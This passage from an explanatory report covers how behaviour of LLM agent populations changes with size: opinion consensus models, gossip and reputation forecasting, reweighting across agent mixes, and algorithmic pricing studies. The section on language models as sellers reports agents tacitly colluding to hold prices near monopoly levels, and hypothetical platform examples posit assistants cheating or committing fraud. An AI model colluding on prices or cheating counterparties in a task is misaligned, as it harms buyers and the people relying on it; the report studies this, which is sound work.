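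In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agreed unanimously in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For nine of the ten models tested, one formula described the chance that an agent chose the first opinion:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The group's average opinion, m, is the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. If 60% of the group holds the first opinion, m is 0.2, and an agent chooses that opinion 50% of the time when β is 0, 60% when β is 1, and 77% when β is 3.

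In a very large group, the average opinion m settles where m = tanh(βm). When β is below 1, the only solution is an even split (m = 0). When β is above 1, the even split becomes unstable and two lopsided outcomes appear, one for each opinion. At β = 1.5, for example, about 93% of agents share one opinion, which can be either of the two.

Unanimity requires a higher β. Even when everyone agrees, each agent has about an e^(−2β) chance of choosing the other opinion. At β = 2, that chance is 1.8%, so a group of 50 has about one dissenter at a time and is often briefly unanimous, while a group of 1,000 has about 18 and is almost never unanimous. The expected number of dissenters falls to one when β = ½ ln N, where N is the number of agents. This value is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above it, the time to reach unanimity grows slowly with group size, but below it, the time grows exponentially,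 and large groups effectively never become unanimous.

For most models, β also fell as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that unanimity becomes impractical at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, tended to have higher limits. But the evidence for the largest groups is limited, since the timing results for GPT-4 Turbo include three runs with 500 agents and one with 1,000.

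The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. Öz (2026) reports similar limits in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, though GPT-4 Turbo's might exceed 1,000. Newer models could have higher limits, or none within a practical range. A group that doesn't reach unanimity can still mostly agree. With β = 2, about 98% of a group of 1,000 would agree, which could be enough to crowd one server or crash a market.

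### Population size is not interaction size

In the naming game, larger populations are more likely to choose the same word, but in the opinion experiment they lose the ability to agree. This is probably because a different quantity grows with the population in each study.

| Experiment | Population size | Whose choices an agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Naming game (Flint and colleagues) | 2 to about 1 million | Its partners in up to five past encounters |
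| Two opinions (De Marzo and colleagues) | 10 to 1,000 | Everyone else |

An agent in the naming game gets the same kind of prompt whether the population is ten or a million. In the opinion experiment, the prompt lists 9 opinions in a group of 10 and 999 in a group of 1,000, so increasing the population also gives each agent more to read. De Marzo and colleagues found no major differences when they had models count items in lists of different lengths, so miscounting probably isn't the explanation. Showing every agent a random sample of 20 opinions, whatever the size of the group, would help separate the effect of a longer list from that of a larger population.

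*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) varied population size and group size separately. Agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds, normally as a population of 12 in groups of four. Each agent could contribute up to 10 tokens a round. The software multiplied contributions by 1.6, so in a group of four, each token returned 0.4 to the agent that gave it.

In some runs, agents also reported after each round what they thought others typically gave and what was acceptable to give, and they saw these answers again before their next choice. Adding this step raised contributions by about 1.3 tokens in groups of four, whether the population was 12, 16 or 20. The effect was 0.6 tokens smaller when groups grew from four to eight and the population stayed at 16. Group size also changed how closely agents' own contributions matched what they thought others typically gave, but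 population size had no clear effect on this.

Muralidharan and colleagues kept the return at 0.4 per token in these comparisons by raising the multiplier for larger groups. This is a cleaner design than that of Willis and colleagues, whose public goods game gave a lower return in larger groups. However, the group-size tests used only three small models, and the overall test for a change in contributions between groups of four and eight was inconclusive. The populations also less than doubled in size, so the experiment could easily miss an effect like those in the naming game.

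On the booking platform, interaction size might be the number of assistants competing for one course, and population size the number on the whole platform. If the platform grows from 100 assistants and one course to 10,000 assistants and 100 courses, competition for each course stays the same. If all 10,000 assistants compete for the same course, both sizes grow, and a sweep that varied only the number of courses would be little help in predicting the result.

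### Running a size sweep

The experimenter first has to decide what to hold fixed as the population grows. If the platform offers 50 places to 100 assistants, it should offer 500 places to 1,000 assistants, or scarcity will change along with size. But if the real platform will gain users without gaining places, the growing scarcity is part of what the experiment should study. The experimenter could then run two sweeps, one with a fixed number of places and one with a fixed number of places per assistant, to learn how much of the change in outcomes comes from size and how much from scarcity.

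Population sizes should grow by a constant factor. Doubling from 2 takes only ten sizes to reach 1,024 and 20 to reach a million, whereas steps of 100 would skip every threshold below 100 and waste runs at the largest sizes. The smallest sizes are worth including because they take little compute and outcomes can change even in small populations. Sizes of 4 and 8 would have fallen on either side of Llama's reversal, and a few more runs at 5, 6 and 7 would have located it.

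#### Equal time and equal standards

To compare populations of different sizes, agents need the same amount of experience at every size. If an experimenter stops each run after 10,000 encounters, each agent takes part in about 2,000 encounters in a population of ten, but only about two in a population of 10,000. Two encounters are too few to fill a memory that holds five, so the large population would look undecided only because the run stopped too early. Flint and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring time in population rounds, each with as many encounters as there are agents.

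A definition of agreement can also become harder to meet as the population grows. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of dissenting, a group of ten is unanimous about 90% of the time and a group of 1,000 almost never is, even though the agents are equally reliable. Flint and colleagues instead count a population of N agents as settled when at least 98% of the last 3N encounters end in a match, so the window grows with the population.

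#### Runs and cost

The number of runs at each population size limits how small a change the sweep can detect. When about half the runs end each way, increasing the number of runs from 50 to 1,000 cuts the margin of error from 14 percentage points to about 3.

At $1.80 per assistant, 30 runs at each of seven sizes from 25 to 1,600 would cost about $171,000 for a single condition, half of it for the largest size. Stopping at 200 assistants would reduce the cost to about $20,000. A sensible plan would be to run the full model up to 200, use a validated stand-in above that, and spend some of the savings on a few full-model runs at one large size.

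#### Reading the results

A threshold appears as a difference in outcomes between neighbouring population sizes that is larger than the margin of error. The experimenter should then test sizes in between and make new runs on both sides, because the biggest jump in a noisy sweep may be luck. Plotting every run also helps, because if half the runs end with everyone using A and half with everyone using B, the average of 50% describes none of them. Near a threshold, runs may also take much longer to settle. In naming games with medium-sized populations, the agents agreed quickly in some runs but stayed divided for a long time in others.

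A plateau is a range of sizes over which the outcome changes by less than a tolerance chosen in advance. Three doublings without a meaningful change are some evidence that the outcome will hold in larger groups, but a plateau can end. Tests of GPT-4o groups with 10, 20 and 40 agents would probably have shown agreement every time, yet the estimated limit for agreement is about 80 agents. An experimenter has better grounds for assuming that a plateau continues beyond the tested sizes if a mean-field prediction gives the same value and the prompts, partners and incentives don't change with size.

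A run is too short if its outcome is still changing when it ends. In the two-state example with the weaker advantage, a very large population that starts evenly split is only 73% A after 50 encounters per agent and needs about 230 to reach 99%. An experimenter who stopped at 50 might wrongly report a stable mixture. Experimenters can check for this by doubling the length of a few runs at the largest population size.

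Starting some runs from all A and others from all B also tests whether the starting point matters. If both kinds end in the same place, it probably doesn't. If they settle in different places, there may be two stable outcomes. If they are still approaching each other when the runs end, the experiment needs more time.

Longer runs don't always let a large population reach agreement. If each doubling of the population adds about the same number of rounds to the time needed to agree, running large populations for longer is feasible. But if each doubling multiplies that time by a larger factor than the last, the population may never settle in practice, and the experimenter should report the mixture that persists instead of waiting for agreement.

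## Predicting a large population from small runs

A size sweep stops at the largest population an experimenter can run, and a mean-field prediction works only if the population is well mixed and someone has already measured how its agents respond. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, offer another way to forecast behavior in larger populations. They study social mechanisms, such as gossip and punishment, that change how agents treat one another. Their method estimates how often a mechanism will reach an agent's decision and, separately, how much it changes the decisions it reaches.

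### Exposure and response

Suppose assistants on the booking platform swap swimming places, and some take a place without handing over the one they promised. Other assistants might learn about a cheat through gossip or through a warning on the platform. Each of these is a route by which information affects decisions. A route's exposure is the share of decisions it reaches, and its response is the change in an agent's behaviour when it does. Wu and Xiao add up the routes:

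E(N) = Σⱼ qⱼ(N) Δⱼ(N) + interactions.

E(N) is the effect of the mechanism in a population of N agents, compared with the same population without the mechanism. For route j, qⱼ is the exposure and Δⱼ is the response.

If gossip reaches 20% of decisions and lowers the chance of accepting a swap by 50 percentage points in those decisions, it contributes −0.10. If the platform's warnings reach 90% of decisions and lower that chance by 10 points, they contribute −0.09. The total is −0.19 unless the routes interact. They would interact if some assistants received both messages, because an assistant that has already refused a swap because of gossip can't refuse it again because of a warning.

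The experimenter can often work out exposure from the code, which specifies who hears a report and how long they remember it. They measure the response by giving single agents the same decision with and without the information. Wu and Xiao forecast a total effect only if they know every route, its response and any important interactions. Otherwise they forecast the exposures and call the total unidentified. Before the large run, they record each forecast, the population sizes it covers and the assumption most likely to fail.

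They also check that the outcome has room to change. If 99% of agents cooperate without punishment, punishment will look useless at every population size.

### Tests with programmed agents

Most of Wu and Xiao's evidence comes from agents that follow simple programmed rules. Because the agents' responses are known exactly, the experiments mainly test the forecasts of exposure.

In one experiment, some agents always defected, and the rest cooperated unless they remembered their current partner defecting. When the software paired agents at random, cooperation collapsed at a population size between 20 and 40. Each agent remembered only its last 20 encounters, so its chance of remembering its next partner was about 66% in a population of 20, 41% in a population of 40, and 2% in a population of 1,000. Cooperation returned when the researchers gave each agent fixed partners.

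In a related game, agents on a ring always met the same two neighbours and copied whichever did best. Having fixed neighbours kept the share of cooperators about the same from 10 agents to 100,000, but that share was only about 10%.

The gossip experiment gave each agent a fixed tendency to help its partner, averaging 65%. An agent whose partner refused to help told four others at random. Hearing such a report cut an agent's chance of helping that partner to a fifth of its usual level, which makes the average response about −0.52. In another version, a public record showed every refusal to everyone. Multiplying exposure by response reproduces the measured effects:

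| Source of reports | Population size | Exposure | Exposure × response | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 10 | 0.75 | −0.39 | −0.387 |
| Gossip | 1,000 | 0.013 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| Public record | 10 to 1,000 | About 0.93 | −0.48 | About −0.48 |

The close match is unsurprising because the researchers programmed the response. The useful result is that gossip faded even though no agent became less willing to act on it. The effects are negative because informed agents helped less. Agents could not become more helpful for fear of being reported, so the experiment measured gossip as a punishment but not as a deterrent.

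Exposure to other agents' choices can also limit a population's accuracy. In another experiment, each agent received a private clue that was right 60% of the time. When agents voted independently, the majority became almost certain to be right as the population grew. When they chose in turn and picked the leading option once it was ahead by two choices, accuracy stayed near 69%, because only about four agents used their own clues.

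### How far gossip reaches

The population size at which gossip fails depends on how many agents each report reaches (its reach) and how many rounds they remember it (its lifetime). Wu and Xiao defined failure as exposure falling below a fixed level, such as 30%. Under this definition, doubling the product of reach and lifetime doubled the population size at which gossip failed. Two systems with the same product but different reaches and lifetimes both failed at about 63 agents.

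An earlier version of this test failed. Doubling the product raised the failure size by only about 19%. Agents in that version could store only 20 reports, so new reports probably pushed out old ones before the old ones expired. Wu and Xiao removed the limit in the later version, but they also changed the definition of failure, so the comparison doesn't prove that memory was the cause.

They suggest an approximate correction for limited memory:

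effective lifetime = 1 / (1/τ + λ/M).

τ is the report lifetime set in the code, in rounds, λ is the number of reports an agent receives per round, and M is the number it can store. If τ is 25 but an agent receives 4 reports per round and can store 20, the effective lifetime is only about 4 rounds. A forecast based on 25 rounds would overstate exposure sixfold.

### Measuring the response of language models

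To measure responses, Wu and Xiao asked language models to decide once whether to keep a credit or give it to a partner, who would receive three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the credit in all 24 trials when it knew nothing about its partner, and in none after one report that this partner had kept a credit earlier. The same report about someone else made no difference.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved similarly, while Claude Opus 4.8 still gave half the time after a report about its partner. DeepSeek V4 Flash never gave after such a report with its reasoning mode on, and always gave with it off. An experimenter therefore has to measure the response using the same model and settings as the deployed agents.

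#### Counts and percentages

The wording of a report can determine whether agents' responses to it depend on population size. Wu and Xiao told agents that the population was 40, 200 or 1,000, and varied how many participants had complained about the partner. The table shows how often agents gave when there were 25 complaints.

| Model and type of report | 40 agents | 200 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
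| Claude Sonnet 5, count only | 75% | 71% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, count and percentage | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek with reasoning, count only | 21% | 50% | 17% |
| DeepSeek with reasoning, count and percentage | 4% | 33% | 54% |

When the report included a percentage, both models became more forgiving as the same 25 complaints made up a smaller share of the population. The researchers detected no such effect in any of the four models they tested when the report gave only counts. The count-only reports also used milder language, so only comparisons along a row are fair. With 24 decisions per cell, the researchers could easily have missed moderate effects of population size.

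Percentages don't always have this effect either. In a separate test, agents learned that 3 of 1,000 participants (0.3%) had complained. GPT-5.5 still gave only 17% of the time, and Gemini only 4%.

A platform could therefore weaken its own reputation system by replacing "25 complaints" with "complaints from 0.25% of users". Every assistant would still see the complaints, but assistants running on some models would respond to them less as the platform grew.

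#### A baseline that moved

Claude's rate of giving without any information rose from roughly 60% to 93% within days, although the model's name hadn't changed. If a bad report always stops an agent from giving, that shift changes the response to a bad report from −0.60 to −0.93 and increases the forecast effect by more than half.

The direction of the response was more stable. Reports about the current partner still reduced giving, and reports about others still had no detectable effect. But one version of a model reacted strongly to percentages, while another version did not. Experimenters should therefore measure the baseline and the response together, shortly before the large run.

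### From single decisions to groups

Wu and Xiao also tested gossip in groups of language-model agents. In their earlier full games, agents had cooperated in almost every round except the last, whatever the payoffs, so there was nothing to gossip about. They therefore added one agent programmed to defect.

In a population of 8, gossip triggered ten sanctions, some of which led to further sanctions. In a population of 64, it reached none of 945 decisions. The forecast, exposure multiplied by response, matched the total effect at both sizes except in the final round. The match at 64 is weak evidence, because when exposure is zero the forecast is zero whatever the response. With only two sizes and one defector tested, the experiment can't show the population size at which gossip begins to fade.

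Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested more thoroughly whether the behavior of individual agents predicts that of a group. They first measured how likely an agent was to share a political post, given how many accounts it followed and how many of those had shared the post. They called the model 200 times for each combination of the two numbers. They then simulated networks of 1,000 agents that made the same decision after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared the post.

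An agent decides again whenever another contact shares, so the chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_m),

where f₁ is its chance of sharing after the first contact does, f₂ its chance after the second, and so on. If these chances are 10%, 20% and 30%, the agent has about a 50% chance of having shared after three contacts have.

Simulations using the measured probabilities closely reproduced how far all four posts spread on three kinds of network, although two posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. The forecasts were much worse when they ignored how many contacts an agent had. An agent almost never shared a post after seeing 2 of its 10 contacts share it, but did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, after seeing 20 of 100 contacts share it. Averaging over agents with different numbers of contacts usually made posts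 appear to spread more easily than they did.

The agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so the measured probabilities fully described their behavior. Agents with memories and personal instructions would be harder to predict. The study also used one small model, Mistral 7B, and one prompt.

The measurements took about two million calls per post, while one full run on the densest network needs at most about 6,000 decisions. Two million calls would have been enough for more than 300 full runs. The measurements are worth making if the experimenter reuses them for many networks or much larger populations.

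Errors also don't necessarily average out in larger groups. Itkin fitted formulas to groups of 16 agents and tested them on groups of up to 128, but the forecast error did not consistently fall as the groups grew.

### Predictions that failed

Wu and Xiao list twelve predictions or tests that failed, gave unclear results or turned out to have poor criteria. They did best on a public library of programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, where all twenty payoff differences they predicted were exactly right. But those programs produce the same result every time, so this success mainly shows that they worked through the code correctly.

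In another group's model of agents with limited memory, they correctly predicted that the mechanism would collapse as the population grew, but it collapsed at a population 2 to 2.5 times larger than predicted. If gossip is forecast to fail at 1,000 agents, it could therefore last until 2,500. Such a forecast is accurate enough for choosing which population sizes to test, but not for setting a safety limit.

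They also predicted how two language models would respond to three complaints expressed with percentages. They forecast that DeepSeek would give 40% of the time in a population of 40 and 68% of the time in a population of 200, with a tolerance of 20 points each way. It gave 50% and 71% of the time. They expected population size to make no difference to Claude Sonnet 5, but this prediction failed on all four criteria. Further tests suggested that Claude ignored complaints below some percentage and acted on those above it.

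Wu and Xiao logged their predictions internally instead of registering them with an independent organisation, so outsiders have to trust the log. The published list of failures does make the log more credible.

### A forecast for the booking platform

Suppose a few assistants on the booking platform cheat a new partner in every round of swaps. Each victim tells four randomly chosen assistants, who remember the report for 25 rounds. At any time, about 4 × 25 = 100 assistants have heard about each cheater. In a population of N assistants, the chance that a cheater's next partner has heard is therefore roughly 100/N once N exceeds 100.

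This approximation is too high when N is close to 100, because many reports go to assistants that already have one. Exposure would be about 64% at N = 100 and 9.5% at N = 1,000, where the approximation gives 10%.

Suppose single-decision tests show that hearing about a cheat makes an assistant 50 percentage points less likely to accept a swap from that cheat. With 10,000 assistants, gossip reaches about 1% of decisions about cheats, so it lowers the average acceptance rate across those decisions by about 0.5 percentage points. A public record that reaches 93% of them lowers it by about 47 points. The operator would have a strong reason to build the record instead of relying on gossip.

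The forecast assumes that:

- Each cheat generates one report per round. If it cheats in a third of rounds, gossip's exposure is a third as large.
- Assistants meet at random across the whole platform. If they swap and gossip only within a town of 200, exposure depends on the 200.
- Assistants have room to remember every report for the full 25 rounds, and they don't pass reports on.
- The response stays at −0.5 as the platform grows, and cheats can't return under new names.
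- Assistants don't learn about cheats in any other way that gossip affects.

An effect of −0.005 is too small to measure cheaply, so the operator should first test the forecast at N = 1,000, where the predicted effect of gossip is about −0.05. Suppose a tenth of the assistants are cheats and each run lasts 50 rounds, with the first 25 left out of the analysis because reports are still building up. At 0.9 cents per decision, ten runs with gossip and ten without would cost $9,000. If assistants accept about 60% of the cheats' swaps without gossip, the margin of error for the estimated effect is about 1 percentage point, or somewhat more because decisions in the same run are correlated.

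Before those runs, the operator could declare that an effect outside the range from −0.03 to −0.07 refutes the forecast. If the effect fell outside that range, the log would help to find the mistake. If gossip reached 30% of decisions instead of 10%, assistants were probably passing reports on. If it reached 10% but had an effect of −0.15, the forecast had used the wrong response or missed a route.

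Passing this test would support but not prove the forecast for 10,000 assistants. A few runs at that size could still refute it, for example if gossip had an effect of −0.05 there too.

### Reweighting for a different mix of agents

The small population may also contain a different mix of agents from the large one. Suppose agents running on model A commit fraud in 2% of transactions when they deal only with one another, and agents running on model B do so in 20%. If A will handle 70% of transactions on the real platform and B will handle 30%, the predicted fraud rate is

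0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out when this kind of calculation is justified. They call an experimental result transportable if researchers can work out the corresponding effect in a new population without repeating the experiment there. In their simplest example, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. They can reweight the results for each age group:

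P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y in the experiment when researchers give treatment x to people of age z. P\*(z) is the share of people of that age in New York, and P\*(y | do(x)) is the predicted probability of y in New York. The formula requires people of the same age to respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. For the fraud forecast, z is the model that an agent runs on.

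#### Choosing the right groups and weights

The weights have to match what the experimenter is counting. If 70% of agents run on A and 30% on B, but each B agent makes twice as many transactions as each A agent, B agents make about 46% of all transactions. The predicted share of fraudulent transactions is then 10.3%.

Reweighting can also fail if the groups are based on a proxy for the trait that affects the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim show this by grouping people by language skill instead of age. Language skill is related to age but doesn't itself affect the outcome. People with the same skill may differ in age between the two cities, and so respond differently.

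Subscription tiers could cause the same problem on a platform. If 80% of premium assistants run on model B in the experiment but only 10% do in deployment, the premium tier's fraud rate would be 16.4% in the experiment and 3.8% in deployment. Reweighting by tier would then overestimate premium fraud more than fourfold.

You can't always detect this mistake from data on the groups alone, because the right calculation depends on what causes the difference between the populations. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results (2013)*, Bareinboim and Pearl give a procedure that takes a diagram of those causes and, if the diagram is correct, determines whether transport is possible.

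#### When agents affect one another

The forecast of 7.4% also depends on both models behaving the same way in a mixed population as they do in a population of one model. That assumption is unsafe, because Grok agents in Emergence World broke far fewer rules in the mixed town than in the all-Grok town.

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that an agent's behaviour depends on which models it interacts with. In the experiment, agents classified a text, saw another agent's contrary answer and explanation, and then decided again. GPT-OSS-20b moved 17% to 79% less towards the other agent's answer when that agent ran on a different model than when both ran on the same one, while Llama 70B moved 13% to 27% more. The models are small or old and the task is unrelated to fraud, but the opposite changes show that no single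 correction would work for every model.

A mixed population may also end up far from an average. *Who Is the Influencer? (2026)* mixed equal numbers of large, medium and small models from the same family in a naming game and started each model with a different label. In its representative runs, every agent eventually adopted the large model's label.

Mixed groups can still be predictable once researchers have data on them. *Physics of Agents (2026)*, the study whose data Itkin reused, reports an experiment with 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Fitted rules predicted the agents' next opinions with a balanced accuracy of about 80% to 82%, where guessing would score 50%. But the researchers fitted and tested the rules on the same network, and apparently on the same mixed group, so the result doesn't show that data from separate populations of each model would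 have been enough to predict the mixed group.

An experimenter can check the fraud forecast by running a small population with the 70/30 mix and recording each model's rate separately, because changes in the two rates can cancel out in the total. If A's rate rose to 5% and B's fell to 13%, the total would still be 7.4%, but a forecast for a different mix based on the original rates would be wrong.

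*Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends transportability to populations whose members affect one another. The method averages the effects measured in the experiment, weighting each by how common that type of agent and network position is in the target population. Suppose a warning has an effect of −0.4 on agents with few contacts and −0.1 on agents with many. In an experiment with equal numbers of each, the average effect is −0.25. If 90% of agents in the target population have few contacts, the predicted effect is −0.37.

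The calculation works only if similar agents in similar positions respond alike in both populations, and if a summary of the neighbours' treatment, such as the share that received a warning, captures everything relevant about it. The experiment must also include every kind of situation that occurs in the target population. If no assistant in the small population competed with 300 others, reweighting can't supply the missing result. Du and colleagues also need to observe the target network, and they note that only partial conclusions are possible without doing so.

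### When to make no forecast

Experimenters should not forecast a total effect if they may have missed an important way it comes about, such as deterrence. Wu and Xiao told every agent in the single-decision tests that participants might write notes about one another, so comparing those agents couldn't show whether the possibility of gossip itself improved their behaviour. If it did, that improvement might persist in a large population even when almost no notes reached the right agent.

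If the effects of the known routes don't add up to the total effect in small runs, that suggests something is missing. Even if they do add up, the list may be incomplete for a large population, because some routes appear only at that scale. For instance, a business that sells background checks on assistants might be worth running with 10,000 customers but not with 50.

The forecast also becomes unreliable if the response changes with population size. Measuring the response at several sizes can show how it changes, but tests with prompts that state populations of 40 to 1,000 provide little basis for a forecast at a million. Even if the prompt never mentions population size, the response may change because interaction size grows with the population.

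Owners can change the population in reaction to the mechanism. If cheats re-register under new names, the public record may still reach 93% of decisions but contain nothing about the current partner. Owners may also copy whichever assistants earn the most, which changes the mix of strategies. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a similar problem in medicine. Once researchers find that cholesterol predicts heart disease, companies start selling products that lower it, and researchers can't assume the old relationship holds in the new population.

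Cascades can make a forecast very sensitive to small errors. Suppose each assistant that hears a report has a 20% chance of telling four more. Each recipient then creates 0.8 new recipients on average, so a report that starts with four recipients eventually reaches about 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20. With 10,000 assistants and a lifetime of 25 rounds, gossip's exposure rises from 1% to about 5%.

If the chance of passing a report on is 24%, each recipient creates 0.96 new recipients on average, and the report reaches about 100 assistants. Exposure is then roughly 25%, or slightly less because some assistants hear the same report twice. An error of 4 percentage points in one response therefore changes the forecast effect from about −0.025 to about −0.125. Above 25%, a report can keep spreading until it runs out of new assistants to reach, so the effect of gossip might not shrink at all as the population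 grows. Baumann and Starnini likewise found that errors in the measured response matter most near the point where a post begins to spread through the whole network.

Exposure can set an upper limit on how much one route contributes, even without a forecast of total fraud. If assistants don't pass reports on and gossip reaches 1% of decisions about cheats, those reports can lower the acceptance rate by at most 1 percentage point, even if every warned assistant refuses. The operator would then know that direct warnings through gossip won't stop the cheats.

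## Which findings have carried over to real populations

A forecast that holds for 10,000 simulated assistants might still fail on a real platform. To learn which kinds of findings carry over, researchers need to compare small or simulated results with larger or real ones. Such comparisons are rarely possible for language-model agents. Moltbook, for example, has a large population but no matching small experiment. The most useful comparisons come from older pricing software and from experiments on people.

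### Pricing programs in a simulated market

Economists worry that sellers' pricing programs could keep prices high without anyone agreeing to it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this with Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. Two simulated firms sold competing products. In each period, each firm saw both prices from the previous period, then picked one of 15 possible prices.

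Each program kept a table of 3,375 entries, one for every combination of the two previous prices and its own next price. An entry estimated the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updated the entry it had just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

Here α is the speed of learning, which was 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ is the weight on future profits, which was 0.95. If the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the best estimate for the next situation is 5.2, the new estimate is about 5.04. The programs began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. Each setting had 1,000 sessions, and a session normally ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

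Calvano and colleagues measured the profit gain:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N).

π is the firms' average profit, π_N is their profit under ordinary competition, and π_M is their profit if a monopolist set both prices. The gain is therefore 0% under competition and 100% under perfect collusion. It came out between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings.

High prices could mean that the programs had failed to learn to undercut each other, so the economists checked for this. Collusion works only if sellers remember price cuts and care about future punishment. The profit gain was small when the programs had no memory, and only 16% when they gave future profits little weight (δ = 0.35). The economists also forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut its own price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced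 cut lowered the first program's long-run profit by about 3–4% on average.

The gain fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. Part of this fall probably came from poorer learning, because with four firms each program had over 750,000 entries to fill but did no extra experimentation. When the programs experimented more in the three-firm case, the gain rose to nearly 75%.

### Margins at German petrol stations

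Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no record of which stations used it, so they treated a station as an adopter if its pricing patterns changed abruptly. Most of these changes came around 2017.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software when local competition is changing, which would affect its margins anyway. The economists therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an instrument, a factor that makes a station more likely to adopt but doesn't otherwise affect its margins. A national chain's decision probably has little to do with a price war in one village. The method would still fail if headquarters changed other pricing policies at the same time.

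In a 2020 working paper, Assad and co-authors report that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted, the figure Hammond and colleagues cite, and didn't change when only one did.

This pattern is more informative than the average increase because better demand prediction alone should also have helped stations without competitors. An increase that appears only when both rivals adopt suggests that the software weakened competition between them. Clark and Ershov, two of the study's authors, write in their summary that adoption "may have softened competition".

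A trial that gave the software to one station in each market would have found no effect on margins. The job-market example had the opposite error, because comparing treated people with their untreated neighbours made a programme look too good. The effect also depends on how widely the software has spread. If 30% of stations adopt independently, both stations adopt in only 9% of two-station markets, and a 28% increase in those markets raises the average margin by about 2.5%. At 90% adoption, both adopt in 81% of the markets and the average rises by about 23%, so an early study could miss most of the eventual harm.

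### How well the simulation predicted the petrol market

The main objection to the petrol study is that the economists inferred from prices which stations had adopted pricing software. A station whose new manager began watching rivals closely could show the same change in pricing. Misidentifying adopters matters most if the errors are related to competition. For example, if the method picked out two-station markets where both managers had started watching each other, it could link higher margins to software that neither used. Even if the method identified every adopter correctly, it wouldn't show what kind of algorithm they had, or whether it punished price cuts as the simulated ones did.

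The two effects also differ in size. In the simulation, cost was 1 and the competitive price was about 1.47. When both programs settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78. The margin over cost therefore rose from 0.47 to 0.78, or by about two-thirds, compared with 28% at the petrol stations. The markets are too different for one figure to refute the other, but a forecast of the increase in petrol margins based on the simulation would have been more than twice the actual increase.

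Critics also consider the learning times unrealistic. With mid-range learning settings, the simulated programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that profits begin to rise long before learning ends. Firms could also train their programs in a simulation before using them.

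When the economists paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the programs had learned in advance worked only with their original partner. They adapted to the new partners in less than a tenth of the time the original training took, but the gain remained somewhat lower than before.

If the petrol study's inferences are sound, the simulation correctly predicted that prices can rise when competitors all use pricing algorithms. But the field data don't show that the petrol stations' software learned to collude the way the simulated programs did.

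### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the long learning period because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them in the same kind of simulated market. Each firm's agent saw all past prices and its own sales, but not the formula for demand. The researchers instructed it to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or punishment or telling it that its competitor was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

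Pairs of agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopolist.

The agents' written reasoning suggests why. With the first version, they wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, the researchers returned a simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war, taken from another session. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Researchers couldn't run the same experiment on human managers, because they can't return a person to an earlier moment and replace their reasoning.

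A 2026 revision of the paper reports that the main results hold with GPT-5.2, with unequal demand, and when the firms use different pricing algorithms. Similar behaviour appears in other games. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and ended up dividing the market between them.

Language models and Q-learning programs reach high prices by very different routes, which makes it more likely that the direction of the effect will transfer. The size of the effect is much less certain, since one harmless-looking sentence in the prompt can change it. There is also less field evidence for language models. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but their own price data come from simulations. They also cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who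 found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That finding covers many kinds of AI, and firms with growing markups may be more likely to buy it.

### From groups of four people to groups of a hundred

Experiments on people test more cleanly whether small groups predict large ones, because researchers can run the same game at both sizes. In the public goods games below, a player earns one cent for each token they keep, while each token they give to the group pays every member a smaller amount, such as 0.30 cents. In a group of four, a contributed token pays out 1.2 cents in total, but the contributor ends up with 0.7 cents less than if they had kept it, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

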